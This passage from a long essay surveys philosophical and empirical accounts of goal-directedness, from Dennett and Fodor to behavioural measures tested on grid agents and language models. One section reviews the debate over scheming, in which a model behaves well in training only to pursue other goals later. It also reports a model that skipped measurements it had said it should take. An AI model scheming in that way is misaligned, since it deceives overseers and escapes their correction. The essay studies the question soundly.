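Another objection is that a goal which exists only in a description is a convenient fiction. Dennett answers by imagining Martians who can predict the motion of every particle in a stockbroker's body. They would foresee the exact finger movements that place an order for shares, but they would miss that many other movements would have placed the same order. That fact is real whether or not anyone describes it. Observers can also be wrong on this view. Those who described Alexander's robot as a blue-minimizer would have predicted its behavior correctly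 all afternoon, but not when it encountered the hologram.

### A state that causes the behaviour

Fodor thought that a desire can explain an action only if it helps cause the action. Dennett (1988) writes in *Review of Fodor, Psychosemantics* that Fodor takes beliefs and desires to be "real, causally involved, determinately contentful states". Fodor starts from the success of everyday psychology, which predicts people so well that its terms probably refer to something.

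Dennett answers that people who doubt such states exist also accept that talking about them is useful, so its usefulness can't show that they exist. He still recommends trying Fodor's bold theory first, much as biologists treated genes as simple units written in DNA and learned enough to see later where that picture was wrong.

In *Psychosemantics* (1987), Fodor replies to the chess example by separating the rules a program follows from the data those rules work on. Dennett's program never consults the rule "get the queen out early" as a step in its computation, so the thought never occurs in the machine, and Fodor's theory doesn't require the machine to store it. The program does compute with the positions on the board, so it must represent them explicitly.

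Dennett and Fodor agree about how the program works but disagree about whether its habit with the queen counts as something it thinks. In people, however, Fodor expects a science of the mind to find separate inner states that correspond to many everyday beliefs and desires, while Dennett sees no reason to expect such a neat match.

In 1990, William Ramsey, Stephen Stich and Joseph Garon argued that some neural networks contain no separate states for individual beliefs. Everyday psychology assumes that a person can hold two relevant beliefs and act on only one. For example, Alice may have two reasons to go to her office, to send email and to see her research assistant, but go because of only one. Ramsey and colleagues trained a network with four hidden units to judge whether 16 sentences, such as "dogs have fur", were true. The same few units and connections took part in every judgement, so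 no separate part stored "dogs have fur", and it made little sense to ask which stored sentence had caused a given answer. A second network, trained on the same sentences plus one more, had different connection strengths throughout.

They concluded that if human memory works like this, beliefs as people ordinarily conceive of them don't exist. The network stored only facts, so extending this conclusion to desires relies on analogy.

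A defender of Fodor can look for beliefs in the network's passing activity instead of its connections. Ramsey and colleagues answered that beliefs last longer than such activity. This argument is weaker for goals, because they can be temporary too. Allen's Pathplan module held a target only for the length of a trip, and in the maze-solving network, changing one activation value often sent the agent somewhere else. At least some trained networks therefore have a separable state that works like a target.

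### A field around the system

Daniel McShea, a biologist and philosopher at Duke University, looks for the source of guidance outside the thing being guided. In *Upper-directed systems*, McShea (2012) argues that organisms, thermostats, torpedoes and evolution share one organization, in which an entity moves within a larger structure that he calls a field. The field explains two signs of goal-directedness: persistence, which is returning to a path after being knocked off it, and plasticity, which is finding the path from different starting points. A homing torpedo shows both because the sound of the target ship surrounds it wherever it strays.

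Babcock and McShea (2023), in *Goal Directedness and the Field Concept*, support this with experiments on dung beetles. After making a ball of dung, a beetle has to get away from the pile, where other beetles might steal the ball, without accidentally circling back. Beetles that could see the Milky Way walked in straight lines, but those that researchers fitted with shields to hide the night sky became disoriented. Someone studying only the beetle's nerves and muscles would have missed what was guiding it.

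The field can be inside the animal, as long as it is outside the part it guides. After researchers cut off a flatworm's head and tail and altered its electrical state, the worm grew a head at each end. It grew two heads again after later cuts, although its genes hadn't changed. Babcock and McShea attribute this to an electrical field that guides the tissues within it.

The theory applies very widely. It counts a ball rolling to the bottom of a bowl as slightly goal-directed, and the swarms of mosquitoes that drive caribou across the Arctic as a field. Babcock and McShea defend this breadth by arguing that goal-directedness comes in degrees, and that nobody wants to give up the concept of a mechanism even though it is just as permissive.

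A more serious difficulty is that one field can guide different systems to different places. Sea turtles use the earth's magnetic field to help them find the beach where they hatched, and Babcock and McShea call the field "the only source of information about the target trajectory". But turtles from different beaches share that field, so something inside each turtle must determine which beach it heads for. *Field goals* gives the example of a self-driving car guided to a waypoint by satellite signals. The satellites broadcast the same signals to every car, and only the car itself stores the waypoint.

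Field theorists can partly accept this. *Agency as Internal Control* (2024) calls certain mechanisms inside the beetle "undeniably necessary". Babcock and McShea count wants and intentions as fields that guide behaviour, so they could treat a stored waypoint as a field around the car's steering process. In *Recent Research*, McShea calls the extension to human wants speculative. The extension would also bring the theory close to Fodor's, since an inner state would then determine the destination.

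### What the organism needs to keep going

Barandiaran and Rama treat a goal as a pattern that behaviour settles towards for a time, but they argue that settling into a state isn't enough to make it a goal. If every state a system settles into were its goal, no system could ever fail, and the ultimate goal of every living thing would be to die. They base their standard for failure on the way an organism maintains itself. The liver and lungs can keep working only if the heart pumps at a suitable rate, so a heart that pumps too slowly is doing badly by the body's own standard.

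They think that habits form a similar network. Each repetition strengthens the nerves and muscles that support a habit, and habits also depend on one another. On their account, an action has a goal when it has a place in this network and meets three conditions. First, it must begin in relation to the goal. If a walker happens on a 50-euro note, picking it up is the goal of bending down but was not the goal of the walk. Second, the agent must be able to correct for disturbances or find another way round an obstacle during the action. Third, success must lead on to something else, and failure must lead the agent to adjust, try another method or give up for a different goal.

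A mistake infants make shows how an action can pass these tests and still go wrong. An experimenter repeatedly hides a toy at place A, where an infant of 8 to 12 months finds it each time. The experimenter then hides it at B in full view, and after a few seconds the infant reaches for A. Barandiaran and Rama argue that the infant is still trying to get the toy, but that the habit of reaching for A conflicts with a short-lived memory of B. Infants sometimes look towards B while moving towards A, and they do better when they can search standing up instead of sitting. Barandiaran and Rama therefore attribute the error to a lack of coordination between processes.

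Barandiaran and Rama's account denies that most machines have purposes of their own. A robot that halts when its task is done may only have reached the end of its instructions, and when a machine fails to do what its designer wanted, the failure usually has no consequences for the machine. Barandiaran and Rama allow that a machine that reliably reaches an end may be called goal-directed even if it doesn't maintain itself. One can object that people also need to understand and stop such machines when the ends are harmful, but that objection is then about which systems should be said to have purposes. Engineers can still apply the tests for the middle and end of an action to a machine, whether or not it maintains itself.

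### What the parts were chosen for

Other philosophers say that a part's purpose depends on its history. On the standard version of this view, a trait is for whatever effects led natural selection to favour it. Hearts are for pumping, not for making noise, because pumping helped earlier animals survive and the noise did not. In a machine, the designer's choices take the place of selection. The view makes mistakes easy to explain, since a heart too weak to pump is still for pumping. A part can also acquire a new purpose, as Herbert's HOME module did when Connell came to rely on it to bring in cans.

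Fodor used a frog to argue that natural selection can't settle what an animal is aiming at. The AI researchers Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope discuss the example in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024). Where small black dots are nearly always flies, a frog that snaps at dots eats as well as one that snaps at flies, so selection can't favour one aim over the other.

Ruth Millikan, a leading defender of the historical view, answers problems of this kind by asking what the rest of the animal needs. The frog's stomach can use flies but not dots, so she takes the frog to be aiming at flies. Belrose and Pope follow the philosopher Alex Rosenberg in denying that the frog has any perfectly definite aim. They argue that selection only had to produce frogs that behave well in the situations they are likely to meet.

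History also seems irrelevant to what a system does now. Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and creating, by chance, an exact copy of a living person. The copy would behave just like the original, yet on the historical view its heart would have no function. Defenders such as Millikan accept this result. They want to explain what counts as working properly, and they can leave predicting the copy's movements to physiology.

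### Is there a slot for the goal?

The dispute over Fodor's realism resembles one in AI safety about scheming. A model is scheming if it behaves well in training only so that it can later pursue some other goal. One argument for expecting schemers is that a great many goals would give a model a reason to scheme, while only a few are harmless, so training will probably produce one of the many that do.

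Belrose and Pope reply that similar reasoning would predict that neural networks can't generalize. Nearly all the functions that fit a set of training examples give wrong answers on new ones, yet trained networks usually do well on them. Someone might answer that counting works for goals even though it fails for behaviours, because a model's goal comes first and explains its behaviour. Belrose and Pope call this assumption goal realism and reject it. Belrose later described the attack on goal realism as a fallback that matters only to people who still think some form of counting is sound.

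A goal realist pictures a network with a slot that holds a goal and an engine that pursues whatever goal is in the slot. Belrose and Pope argue that training is unlikely to produce this arrangement because it is inefficient. The engine would have to retain information that could serve any possible goal and forgo shortcuts that suit one task. They expect training to produce a collection of rules of thumb instead, with different ones active in different situations. In that case, saying that the network has a goal is a way of summarizing its behaviour, much as it is for Dennett.

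They add that even a stored objective may not describe what a system does. Their example is an imaginary hospital planner. A language model proposes plans for an operation, a classifier trained on past cases estimates the chance that each will lead to a malpractice lawsuit, and the system picks the plan with the lowest estimate. With a huge number of proposals, the winner would probably exploit a quirk of the classifier, such as by telling staff to clean the operating room constantly and never operate. It would not be a plot to prevent lawsuits, such as blackmailing the hospital's managers, because the past cases would not have taught the classifier to give such plots extreme scores.

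This example is good evidence against reading a system's aim directly from its stored objective. But the system could still cause harm, since the patients would go without surgery.

Belrose and Pope criticize Joe Carlsmith's report on scheming, but Carlsmith also doubts that networks will have a neat slot for goals. *“Clean” vs. “messy” goal-directedness* (Carlsmith 2023) calls goal-directedness clean when a system's goal is separable from the abilities that serve it, and messy when it comes from "a tangled kludge of locally-activated heuristics", in which goals, beliefs and skills are hard to tell apart. Messy systems tend to be more brittle, because a rule of thumb that works for trading bonds may fail for trading cryptocurrency. But humans are at least partly messy and still make long-term plans and seek power, so the lack of a slot is not enough to make a system safe.

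Carlsmith also thinks that messiness weakens some arguments for scheming. Training might not be able to turn an honest model into a schemer with one small change, since it would have to alter many habits together. A messy schemer might also do its assigned work less well. Carlsmith compares Fred, who loves his job on a factory farm, with Bob, who hates the same job but wants money to give to animal charities. Bob's compassion would probably slow him down. In *The goal guarding hypothesis*, another part of the report, Carlsmith examines the argument that training will stop changing a model's goal once the goal earns high reward, and finds that the argument makes most sense for clean systems.

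Carlsmith and his critics therefore agree on much about the inside of a network. They disagree mostly about new situations. Belrose and Pope write that well-behaved systems are "aimed at the right things" in every way that matters in practice, but they call it an open question which learned patterns will prevail in unfamiliar circumstances. Carlsmith's discussion of schemers assumes that advanced models will pursue coherent ends in such circumstances, and he names confusion about goal-directedness as one of the most likely ways the field may be misguided. Experiments on trained models could help answer this question even if philosophers never agree on what a goal is.

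Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that such experiments could measure goal-directedness. If a goal is just a description that predicts well, several descriptions may predict equally well, and no measurement can determine which is the real one. They argue that looking inside the agent doesn't help, because different mechanisms can pursue the same goal and part of a goal may lie outside the agent. For example, a mouse that looks only for something yellow may still be searching for cheese. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two classification tasks, then tried to train another classifier to identify each network's task from its weights, but it did no better than chance.

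That result shows that raw weights can be a poor place to look for a network's task, but not that the task is a matter of interpretation. One could presumably have identified each network's task by running it on examples of both tasks. The point about rival descriptions is stronger, but two descriptions that fit all of a system's past behaviour can still predict different next moves, and then what the system does can rule one of them out.

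### Five answers about one robot

Herbert makes it easier to separate the real disagreements from the verbal ones, because its wiring is known.

| Answer | Where Herbert's goal of collecting cans would be | What would change it |
|---|---|---|
| Observer's description (Dennett) | In a pattern that the description captures | Any change that makes another description predict better |
| Stored state (Fodor) | Nowhere in the arm controller | Adding a stored goal that the controller uses |
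| Surrounding field (McShea) | In whatever outside structure guides the robot | Different surroundings |
| Self-maintenance (Barandiaran and Rama) | Nowhere, because Herbert doesn't need cans to keep going | Making Herbert's upkeep depend on cans |
| Maker's choices | In Connell's reasons for choosing the parts | New reasons for keeping or altering the parts |

Suppose a can slips out of Herbert's fingers just after they close. An observer who has successfully described Herbert as a can collector would expect it to reach for the can again. Someone who has examined the arm controller and found no stored goal would expect the arm to retract anyway, because HOME responds to a stationary arm whether the hand is full or empty. The second prediction follows from Connell's design, so examining the controller helps to predict what Herbert does here. Dennett could accept this, since he recommends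 using knowledge of the design when the intentional stance fails. Herbert would also fail Barandiaran and Rama's test for the end of an action, unless some other behaviour happened to start a new search.

The field theory best explains Herbert's journey home. Herbert uses a compass, so it steers by the earth's magnetic field, as a turtle does, and a strong magnet in the corridor could send it the wrong way without any change to the robot. The theory explains Herbert's search for cans less well. Herbert detects cans with beams it sends out, so no large structure surrounds the robot and directs it towards a can from wherever it is.

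When Herbert grips a person's hand, the disagreement is mainly about words, because anyone who knows that GRAB responds to a broken beam will predict the grip. On the historical view, the grip is a mistake because Connell chose the parts to collect cans. Barandiaran and Rama would say that nothing has gone wrong for Herbert, because it loses nothing by gripping the hand. An observer could avoid the word "mistake" by describing Herbert as a collector of anything that fits between its fingers, rather than of cans. As with Fodor's frog, behaviour would not favour either description in an office where only cans ever came between the fingers.

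Herbert fits the zoologist David McFarland's term "goal-seeking system". According to *Guilty Robots* (2009), a discussion of McFarland's book on robot and animal minds, such a system works towards a goal "without the goal being represented within the system". The term leaves open whether the goal belongs to Herbert or to Connell. The answer doesn't change what the arm does next, but it does affect what counts as a repair. An engineer who takes Connell's purpose as the standard will try to stop Herbert gripping hands, while one who goes only by Herbert's behaviour has no reason to.

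## Can goal-directedness be measured from behaviour alone?

Herbert's wiring is known, but most observers have only a record of what a machine did in various situations. Several researchers have tried to use such records to calculate how goal-directed a machine is, without first looking for a goal representation. They start from Dennett's intentional stance and replace the observer's judgement with a formula or an experiment.

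### Goal or reflex?

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) compares two ways of describing a system. A device description lists the system's response to each input. An agent description names a goal and predicts that the system will usually do what best serves it. A falling stone is easier to describe as a device, because a wish to reach the ground doesn't explain why its path is a parabola. For a thermostat, the two descriptions are about equally simple. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, contains a network that only turns board positions into moves. Describing that network as a device takes a long list of numbers, but the goal of winning at Go can be stated in a few words, so a purely reactive system can count as an agent.

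The calculation starts with even odds between the two kinds of description. For each kind, it finds the probability of the moves the system made, averaged over all the devices or all the goals under consideration, with some allowance for errors. By Bayes' rule, the ratio of these two probabilities is the new odds.

Orseau and his co-authors tried this on a triangle that moved around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The triangle could be described as a device that reacted only to its last move and what was directly in front of it, which makes 24 possible situations, or as an agent that aimed for any one of the balloons. The table gives the odds for five paths, calculated from the published probabilities.

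| Path | Better description | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| Running in circles for 25 steps | Device | Over 200 million to 1 |
| Turning whenever it met a wall | Device | Over 30 million to 1 |
| Going straight to a balloon | Agent | About 940 to 1 |
| Reaching a distant balloon in 66 steps when 36 would do | Agent | Nearly 100,000 to 1 |
| Making 100 random moves | Device | About 12 to 1 |

The inefficient path gave stronger evidence of a goal than the direct one, because the distant balloon was hard to reach by reflexes alone. The result for the random path is less informative, because the method assumes that every system is either a device or an agent, and both descriptions fitted the random moves badly.

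The odds also depend on which goals the observer includes. On another path, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards a different one. The device description fitted this path better if agents had to keep the same goal throughout, but the agent description fitted much better if they could occasionally switch goals.

Xu and Rivera (2024) point out in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* that this method has been tried only in small gridworlds. It also works poorly for very simple choices. If a system only chooses between left and right, the description of its behaviour is already so short that naming a goal can hardly shorten it.

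### How much better than chance?

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) proposed a score called maximum entropy goal-directedness, which works even for a single choice between two options. An observer picks a candidate goal, written as a utility function that gives each outcome a number. The score measures how much better the observer can predict the system's choices by assuming that it pursues this goal imperfectly than by assuming that it chooses at random.

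The imperfect pursuer is a noisy optimizer. It picks each option with a probability proportional to exp(β × the option's expected utility). When β is zero, it chooses at random, and as β grows, it picks the best option more and more reliably. For each level of success, this is the most random behaviour that achieves it, so the model assumes nothing about the system beyond how well it does. The score uses whichever β predicts the system best:

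score = max over β of E[ Σ ( ln p(choice | situation, β) − ln(1/n) ) ]

Here p is the probability that the noisy optimizer assigns to the system's choice, and n is the number of options. The sum runs over all decisions, and E is the average over the system's actual behaviour. The result is in nats, the unit of information for natural logarithms.

A hypothetical robot chooses between left and right at each step and goes right 90 per cent of the time. A can is always on the right. Reaching the can has a utility of 1, and missing it has a utility of −1. The best-fitting noisy optimizer has a β of about 1.1 and also goes right 90 per cent of the time. The average logarithm of its predictions is 0.9 ln 0.9 + 0.1 ln 0.1, or −0.325. For a coin toss, the average is −ln 2, or −0.693. The difference is about 0.368 nats per decision, so ten decisions would on average favour the noisy optimizer over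 the coin toss by about 40 to 1.

The goal "go right" also scores 0.368, because going right and reaching the can are the same thing here. Suppose someone moves the can to the left and the robot still goes right as often as before.

| Position of the can | "Go right" | "Reach the can", β zero or more | "Reach the can", any β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always on the right | 0.368 | 0.368 | 0.368 |
| Always on the left | 0.368 | 0 | 0.368 |
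| On each side half the time | 0.368 | 0 | 0 |

With the can on the left, the robot reaches it only 10 per cent of the time. If β can't be negative, the can-seeking model that best fits this behaviour picks a side at random, so the score is 0. The original definition allows negative values of β, which describe a system that tends to pick the worst option. A robot that avoids the can 90 per cent of the time then scores as high as one that reaches it 90 per cent of the time. MacDermott and colleagues defend this by arguing that neither result is likely to be an accident, and they suggest a variant that gives avoidance a negative score. If the can is on each side half the time, the robot reaches it half the time, and the score is 0 whether or not β can be negative.

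As with Fodor's frog, nobody could have told the two goals apart from any amount of data while the can stayed on the right. MacDermott and colleagues concede that their score describes a system only in the conditions where it was observed, and that a goal may predict behaviour well there merely because it is correlated with the true one.

One might also object that "go right" is a habit and not a goal. Any system that always does the same thing in the same situation gets the highest possible score if its own actions count as the outcome. MacDermott and colleagues therefore recommend measuring against outcomes in the world, and warn that scoring a language model against the text it writes would reveal little. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) argues more generally that calling a system goal-directed in any meaningful sense requires a reference point, and that the choice of that point is arbitrary.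 A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees, for example, perfectly fits the goal of setting the room to 20 degrees. The score does depend on the reference point, but "arbitrary" seems too strong in practice, since someone who wants cans collected has a good reason to measure against cans.

If nobody knows which goal to test, a computer can search a large family of utility functions for the one that best predicts the agent's behaviour. MacDermott and colleagues did this in CliffWorld, a 4 by 10 grid where an agent has to reach a goal without falling off a cliff, while wind sometimes blows it towards the edge. When they enlarged the goal from one square to between two and four, an optimal agent's score for the stated goal fell from 37.8 to between 16.8 and 21.4, because reaching a bigger target is weaker evidence of aiming at it. The best utility function the search found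 still scored 32 to 35, because the agent always went to the nearest goal squares, and a goal limited to those squares predicted its path better.

In another CliffWorld test, an agent that followed the optimal route but moved randomly 10 per cent of the time scored only 2.4 for the environment's own reward, compared with 26.1 for the best utility function found. This is probably partly because the measure models the agent as a noisy optimizer, which makes serious mistakes less often than minor ones, whereas this agent's random moves were just as common beside the cliff as elsewhere. A system can therefore have a goal and still score low for it because its errors follow a different pattern from the model's.

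### Would it act differently if its actions had different effects?

A rock may happen to be exactly the right size to block a pipe. Someone who looks only at what the rock does might conclude that it is very good at stopping water. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) excludes such cases by defining agents as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions influenced the world in a different way. The rock is not an agent under this definition, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

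Their main example is a mouse on ice. It can go left or right, and it slips in the opposite direction a quarter of the time. The cheese is on the right 90 per cent of the time. If the mouse goes right, it gets the cheese with a probability of 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1, or 0.7. If it goes left, its chance is 0.3. If the ice becomes so slippery that the mouse slips three-quarters of the time, the two chances swap, and a mouse that has had time to learn about the change will start going left.

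A further intervention distinguishes the mouse's goal from its means of reaching that goal. Suppose we change the setup so that the mouse's final position no longer affects whether it gets cheese. If the mouse then stops adapting to changes in the ice, it cared about its position only as a way to get cheese.

The robot that goes right 90 per cent of the time fails this kind of test because its behaviour doesn't change when someone moves the can to the left. Its designer wanted it to reach the can, and would have built it to go left if they had known the can would be there, so the robot and designer together pass. Kenton and colleagues reach the same conclusion about a thermostat whose heater has been changed into a cooler. The thermostat still switches the device on when it is cold, but designers who knew about the change would have made a different thermostat. Likewise, a network trained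 by reward and then frozen usually fails, while the process that trained it passes.

Adding a sensor doesn't necessarily make a system an agent by this definition. A robot that steers towards a can it detects would follow the can if it moved, but if someone swapped the wires to its motors, it would drive away from the can every time. With its motors reversed, Herbert's HOME module would likewise push the hand further from its stored target. So a system can contain a minimal goal representation without meeting the definition.

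Kenton and colleagues consider it an important insight that simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from the process that created them. This supports Alexander's view that the goal of destroying blue things belonged to the agency that ordered the robot. It also limits what an engineer can learn about a finished machine from the test, because a frozen network can fail it and still pursue something harmful very competently in the conditions it was trained for.

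Kenton and colleagues' procedure can also find more than one agent in a machine. In a common training set-up called actor-critic, one component, the critic, estimates how much reward each action will bring, and another, the actor, chooses the action with the highest estimate. The procedure identifies both as agents. The critic aims for accurate estimates, and the actor aims for actions the critic rates highly. If the procedure treats the two as a single unit, it finds one agent that pursues reward. Someone who modelled only the critic as an agent might wrongly conclude that the system wasn't trying to influence the reward.

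The procedure can also merge agents. When a person and a robot share exactly the same utility, it assigns all their decisions to one agent. Kenton and colleagues regard this as an error caused by violating one of the method's assumptions. The error is a problem for machines like Herbert, because an observer most wants a correct count when the modules all serve one purpose.

A record of behaviour is not enough for the test, because someone has to be able to change how the world responds and the system has to have a chance to learn about the change. The results also depend on which variables the experimenter models. If the experimenter leaves out what an agent values, the procedure will label whatever leads to it as the goal. MacDermott and colleagues, two of whom also worked on *Discovering Agents*, later objected that the same mouse can count as an agent or not depending on whether the modeller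 writes certain facts about the world as separate variables. Their own score avoids this problem but does not test the system under changed conditions.

### The same behaviour with different preferences

Every method described so far assumes something about how a system gets from its goal to its actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, showed how much the inferred goal depends on that assumption. They modelled behaviour as the product of a reward function, which specifies what the agent wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into actions and includes all the agent's biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the resulting behaviour.

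Any reward function is compatible with any behaviour, given a suitable planner. A person who eats a whole cake may want cake and plan well, or may want to avoid cake and have no self-control. Watching the person in more situations doesn't resolve the ambiguity, which Armstrong and Mindermann show remains even for an observer who already knows what the agent would do in every possible state.

A natural reply is to choose the simplest explanation. But some of the simplest explanations are absurd ones:

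- The agent wants to do exactly what it does, and always does what it wants.
- The agent wants to avoid exactly what it does, and always does the opposite of what it wants.
- The agent wants nothing, and its planner produces this behaviour anyway.

All of these explanations can be built from a description of the behaviour with very little added, and no complete explanation can be much shorter than the behaviour it has to produce. A realistic account of human wants and biases is longer. Reversing both parts of such an account, so that the agent wants the opposite and plans to get the opposite of what it wants, adds only a few symbols. Armstrong and Mindermann admit that a programming language could be designed so that the realistic account would be shortest, so they state this part of their argument less formally than the rest.

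They conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions", which are assumptions about preferences or rationality that can't come from the behaviour itself. One example is the rule that β can't be negative, which excludes the possibility that the robot hates cans and keeps blundering into them.

The rival explanations all predict the same actions, so someone who only wants to predict an agent can ignore the difference between them, but anyone who has to help or repair the agent can't. For instance, behaviour alone won't show whether a machine that knocked over a patient meant to or planned its route badly, and the two faults might need different repairs.

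### Prediction outside the observed conditions

Even an observer who knows what an agent wants may be unable to predict what the agent will do in a new situation. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, assume an ideal case in which the agent always does what it believes is best, the agent has learned exactly how its decisions turn out under the original conditions, and the observer has all the data about those decisions and outcomes.

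Bellot and his co-authors give the example of a medical AI that chooses between treatments A and B. A succeeds in 40 per cent of cases and B in 60 per cent, so the AI prefers B. Blood pressure also affects the outcome. The hospital wants to use the AI for patients taking a second drug that holds their blood pressure at one fixed level. Bellot and his co-authors construct two models of how the body works, both of which fit every observation. The published equations give the success rates that each model implies for these new patients.

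| | Treatment A | Treatment B |
|---|---|---|
| Observed patients, under either model | 40% | 60% |
| New patients, first model | 20% | 80% |
| New patients, second model | 80% | 40% |

Although the two AIs have the same goal and have behaved identically until now, the one that learned the first model will choose B for the new patients, and the one that learned the second will choose A.

Bellot and colleagues also worked out when prediction is possible. In the example, 40 per cent of the observed patients had the relevant blood pressure naturally. B succeeded for all of them, so its success rate among the new patients must be between 40 and 100 per cent. A succeeded for half of them, so its rate must be between 20 and 80 per cent. These ranges overlap, so an observer can't rule out either treatment.

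Now suppose that 90 per cent of the observed patients had that blood pressure. If B had succeeded for 70 per cent of all patients while they had it, and A for 20 per cent, then B's rate would be at least 70 per cent and A's at most 30. The AI would be certain to choose B. So observers can sometimes prove that an agent won't take a particular action, but mostly in conditions that were already common in the data. Such a proof could be a useful safety guarantee. Bellot and colleagues also prove that observers can't determine some things from behaviour, such as whether the AI believes its decisions are fair or harmful.

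### Missing cheese and rival mice

Rajcic and Søgaard tested MacDermott and colleagues' definition on some odd cases. In one, a mouse looks for cheese in a grid that contains none. No route is better than any other, so wandering at random is as good as any other way of pursuing cheese. In another, a stone takes the mouse's place. It can't move, so what it does is already the best it can do. They argue that a definition based on optimal behaviour risks counting everything as directed towards whatever it can't influence.

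Proposition 3.3 in MacDermott and colleagues' paper addresses both cases, because it gives a system a score of 0 for any utility the system can't affect. If every choice leads to the same expected utility, the only noisy optimizer left to compare the system with chooses at random, so it predicts the system's behaviour no better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that this may deal with the stone, but add that 0 is then also the highest score any behaviour could get, so all behaviours count as equally goal-directed.

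They are less sure about a third case, in which a black hole replaces the cheese and swallows the mouse whichever way it goes, and think the answer depends on what it means to affect a utility. But the definition seems to give a score of 0 again, since the mouse's choices don't change the expected utility.

These cases are more damaging if the score is supposed to measure how much the mouse wants cheese. A hungry mouse in an empty grid may want cheese badly. But MacDermott and colleagues describe the score as a measure of evidence, and say a lack of evidence doesn't mean a lack of goal-directedness. The obvious remedy is to put cheese in the grid and observe the mouse again.

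Goal-directedness is harder to measure with two mice. Each mouse smells the cheese and watches the other while deciding where to go. If one moves away from the cheese, the other has to work out whether it is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. What each mouse should do depends on how the other decides, so the observer can't score either one alone. Game theory offers ways to calculate the best decisions for both, but Rajcic and Søgaard point out that the computation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. This is a serious practical obstacle to measuring language-model agents that work in groups, but it doesn't show that there is nothing to measure.

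### Unwilling or unable?

When a language model builds a poor tower of blocks, it may lack the skill, or it may have the skill and not use it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate the two. They compare what a model achieves with what it could have achieved by making full use of its abilities:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) ÷ (best result with the model's abilities − random result)

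A score of 1 means that the model used its abilities fully, and 0 means that it did no better than chance.

In one task, the model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. The blocks are between 5 and 10 centimetres high, and the model can measure each as often as it likes, but the readings are typically off by about a tenth. To find out how well the model can measure, Everitt and colleagues separately asked it to estimate the height of one block. They then simulated 10,000 towers that a builder with the same measuring errors would have chosen.

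For example, with four blocks a random pair averages 15 centimetres and the tallest pair 17. Suppose that a model's measuring errors would let it average 16.8, but its towers average only 16.35. Its score is 1.35 ÷ 1.8, or 0.75. A second model that measures badly could build towers of only 16 centimetres and still score 1, if that was the best its measurements allowed. (The two models are invented.)

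Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, running each task 30 times with three, four and five blocks. Every model took significantly fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run with five blocks, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take several measurements, then went ahead without them and built worse towers than it could have.

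Longer conversations didn't fully explain the drop. Gemini models generally did better when they were given the same steps one at a time within a single conversation than when they had to organize the whole task themselves.

High ability did not guarantee a high score. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were nearly perfect at building a given arrangement of blocks, but no better than the other models when they also had to work out the arrangement, so they scored lower. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to using their full abilities. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four main tasks. Gemini 2.0 Flash did better when told to "really go for it" and worse when told that its answer didn't matter, but even with encouragement it fell well short of what its abilities allowed.

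The method relies on models doing their best in the short tasks. If a model is careless there too, the researchers will underestimate its abilities and its score will be too high. A low score may also reflect some other aim, such as a trained habit of keeping answers short. Rajcic and Søgaard suggest that accounting for ability could in theory deal with cases like the stone, but a stone's best result is the same as a random one, so the formula would divide zero by zero and give no score. All eight models date from spring 2025 or earlier, and later ones may not fall short of their abilities in the same ways.

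Arghal and colleagues followed up this work in 2026 with behavioural tests of OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B as it navigated grids. They reflected and rotated the grids, and swapped the start and the goal. None of these changes significantly affected the model's performance. A system with a fixed preference for going right would probably have failed at least one test.

They also put goal-like objects in the grid. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When there was no door, so the key was useless, it still picked up the key in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its wrong moves took it closer to the key. In a third set of grids, two equally short paths led to the goal, and a useless key lay on one of them. The model collected the key in 67 per cent of runs and reached the goal slightly less often than in matching grids without a key (71 against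 76 per cent).

A success rate alone would have hidden most of this behaviour, since the model reached the goal in 99 per cent of the runs with a useless key and no door. But the moves alone aren't enough to tell why the key attracted it. The model may have mistaken the key for something it needed, or keys may attract it whether or not they are useful. Arghal and colleagues conclude that researchers also have to examine a model's internal activity.

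## Do brains and trained networks store goals in identifiable places?

In the grid-world tests, the language model GPT-OSS-20B was drawn to a useless key, and it was impossible to tell why from its moves. Examining a system's internals may answer such questions, but it can mislead in two ways.

A system may carry information that it doesn't use. A car's fuel gauge shows how much petrol is in the tank, but pushing the needle up won't make the car go further. Similarly, a probe can read a fact from a network's activity even if the network's behaviour doesn't depend on that activity. Researchers can only find out whether it does by changing the activity and seeing whether the behaviour changes.

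Second, a system can represent where something is without representing that it is wanted. A navigation program may store the position of every petrol station in a city but only one destination. Molinaro and Collins (2023), in *A goal-centric outlook on learning*, define goals as "representations of future states an agent is motivated to realize". A record of a target's position doesn't include that motivation.

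Researchers can look for motivation in the brain by changing an animal's task while keeping what it sees the same. Molinaro and Collins describe an experiment in which monkeys judged either the colour of moving dots or their main direction. Cells in the prefrontal cortex responded differently to the same dots depending on the task. In another study, cells in the parietal lobe responded differently during the same grasping movement depending on whether the object was to be eaten or put somewhere. The cells' activity therefore carried information about the purpose, but recording it can't show whether the cells helped to achieve that purpose.

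### A direction in a fly's brain

Two 2024 papers in *Nature* suggest that fruit flies have an internal signal for the direction they are trying to walk in. In the 1980s, Brooks had hoped to match the intelligence of insects with robots that had no central model of the world and no stored goals.

Mussells Pires, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Converting an allocentric goal into an egocentric steering signal*, fixed flies in place on a small floating ball. A blue bar on a screen moved as the fly turned the ball, much as the sun seems to move when a person turns. Flies in this setup often choose an arbitrary direction and keep to it for hundreds of body lengths.

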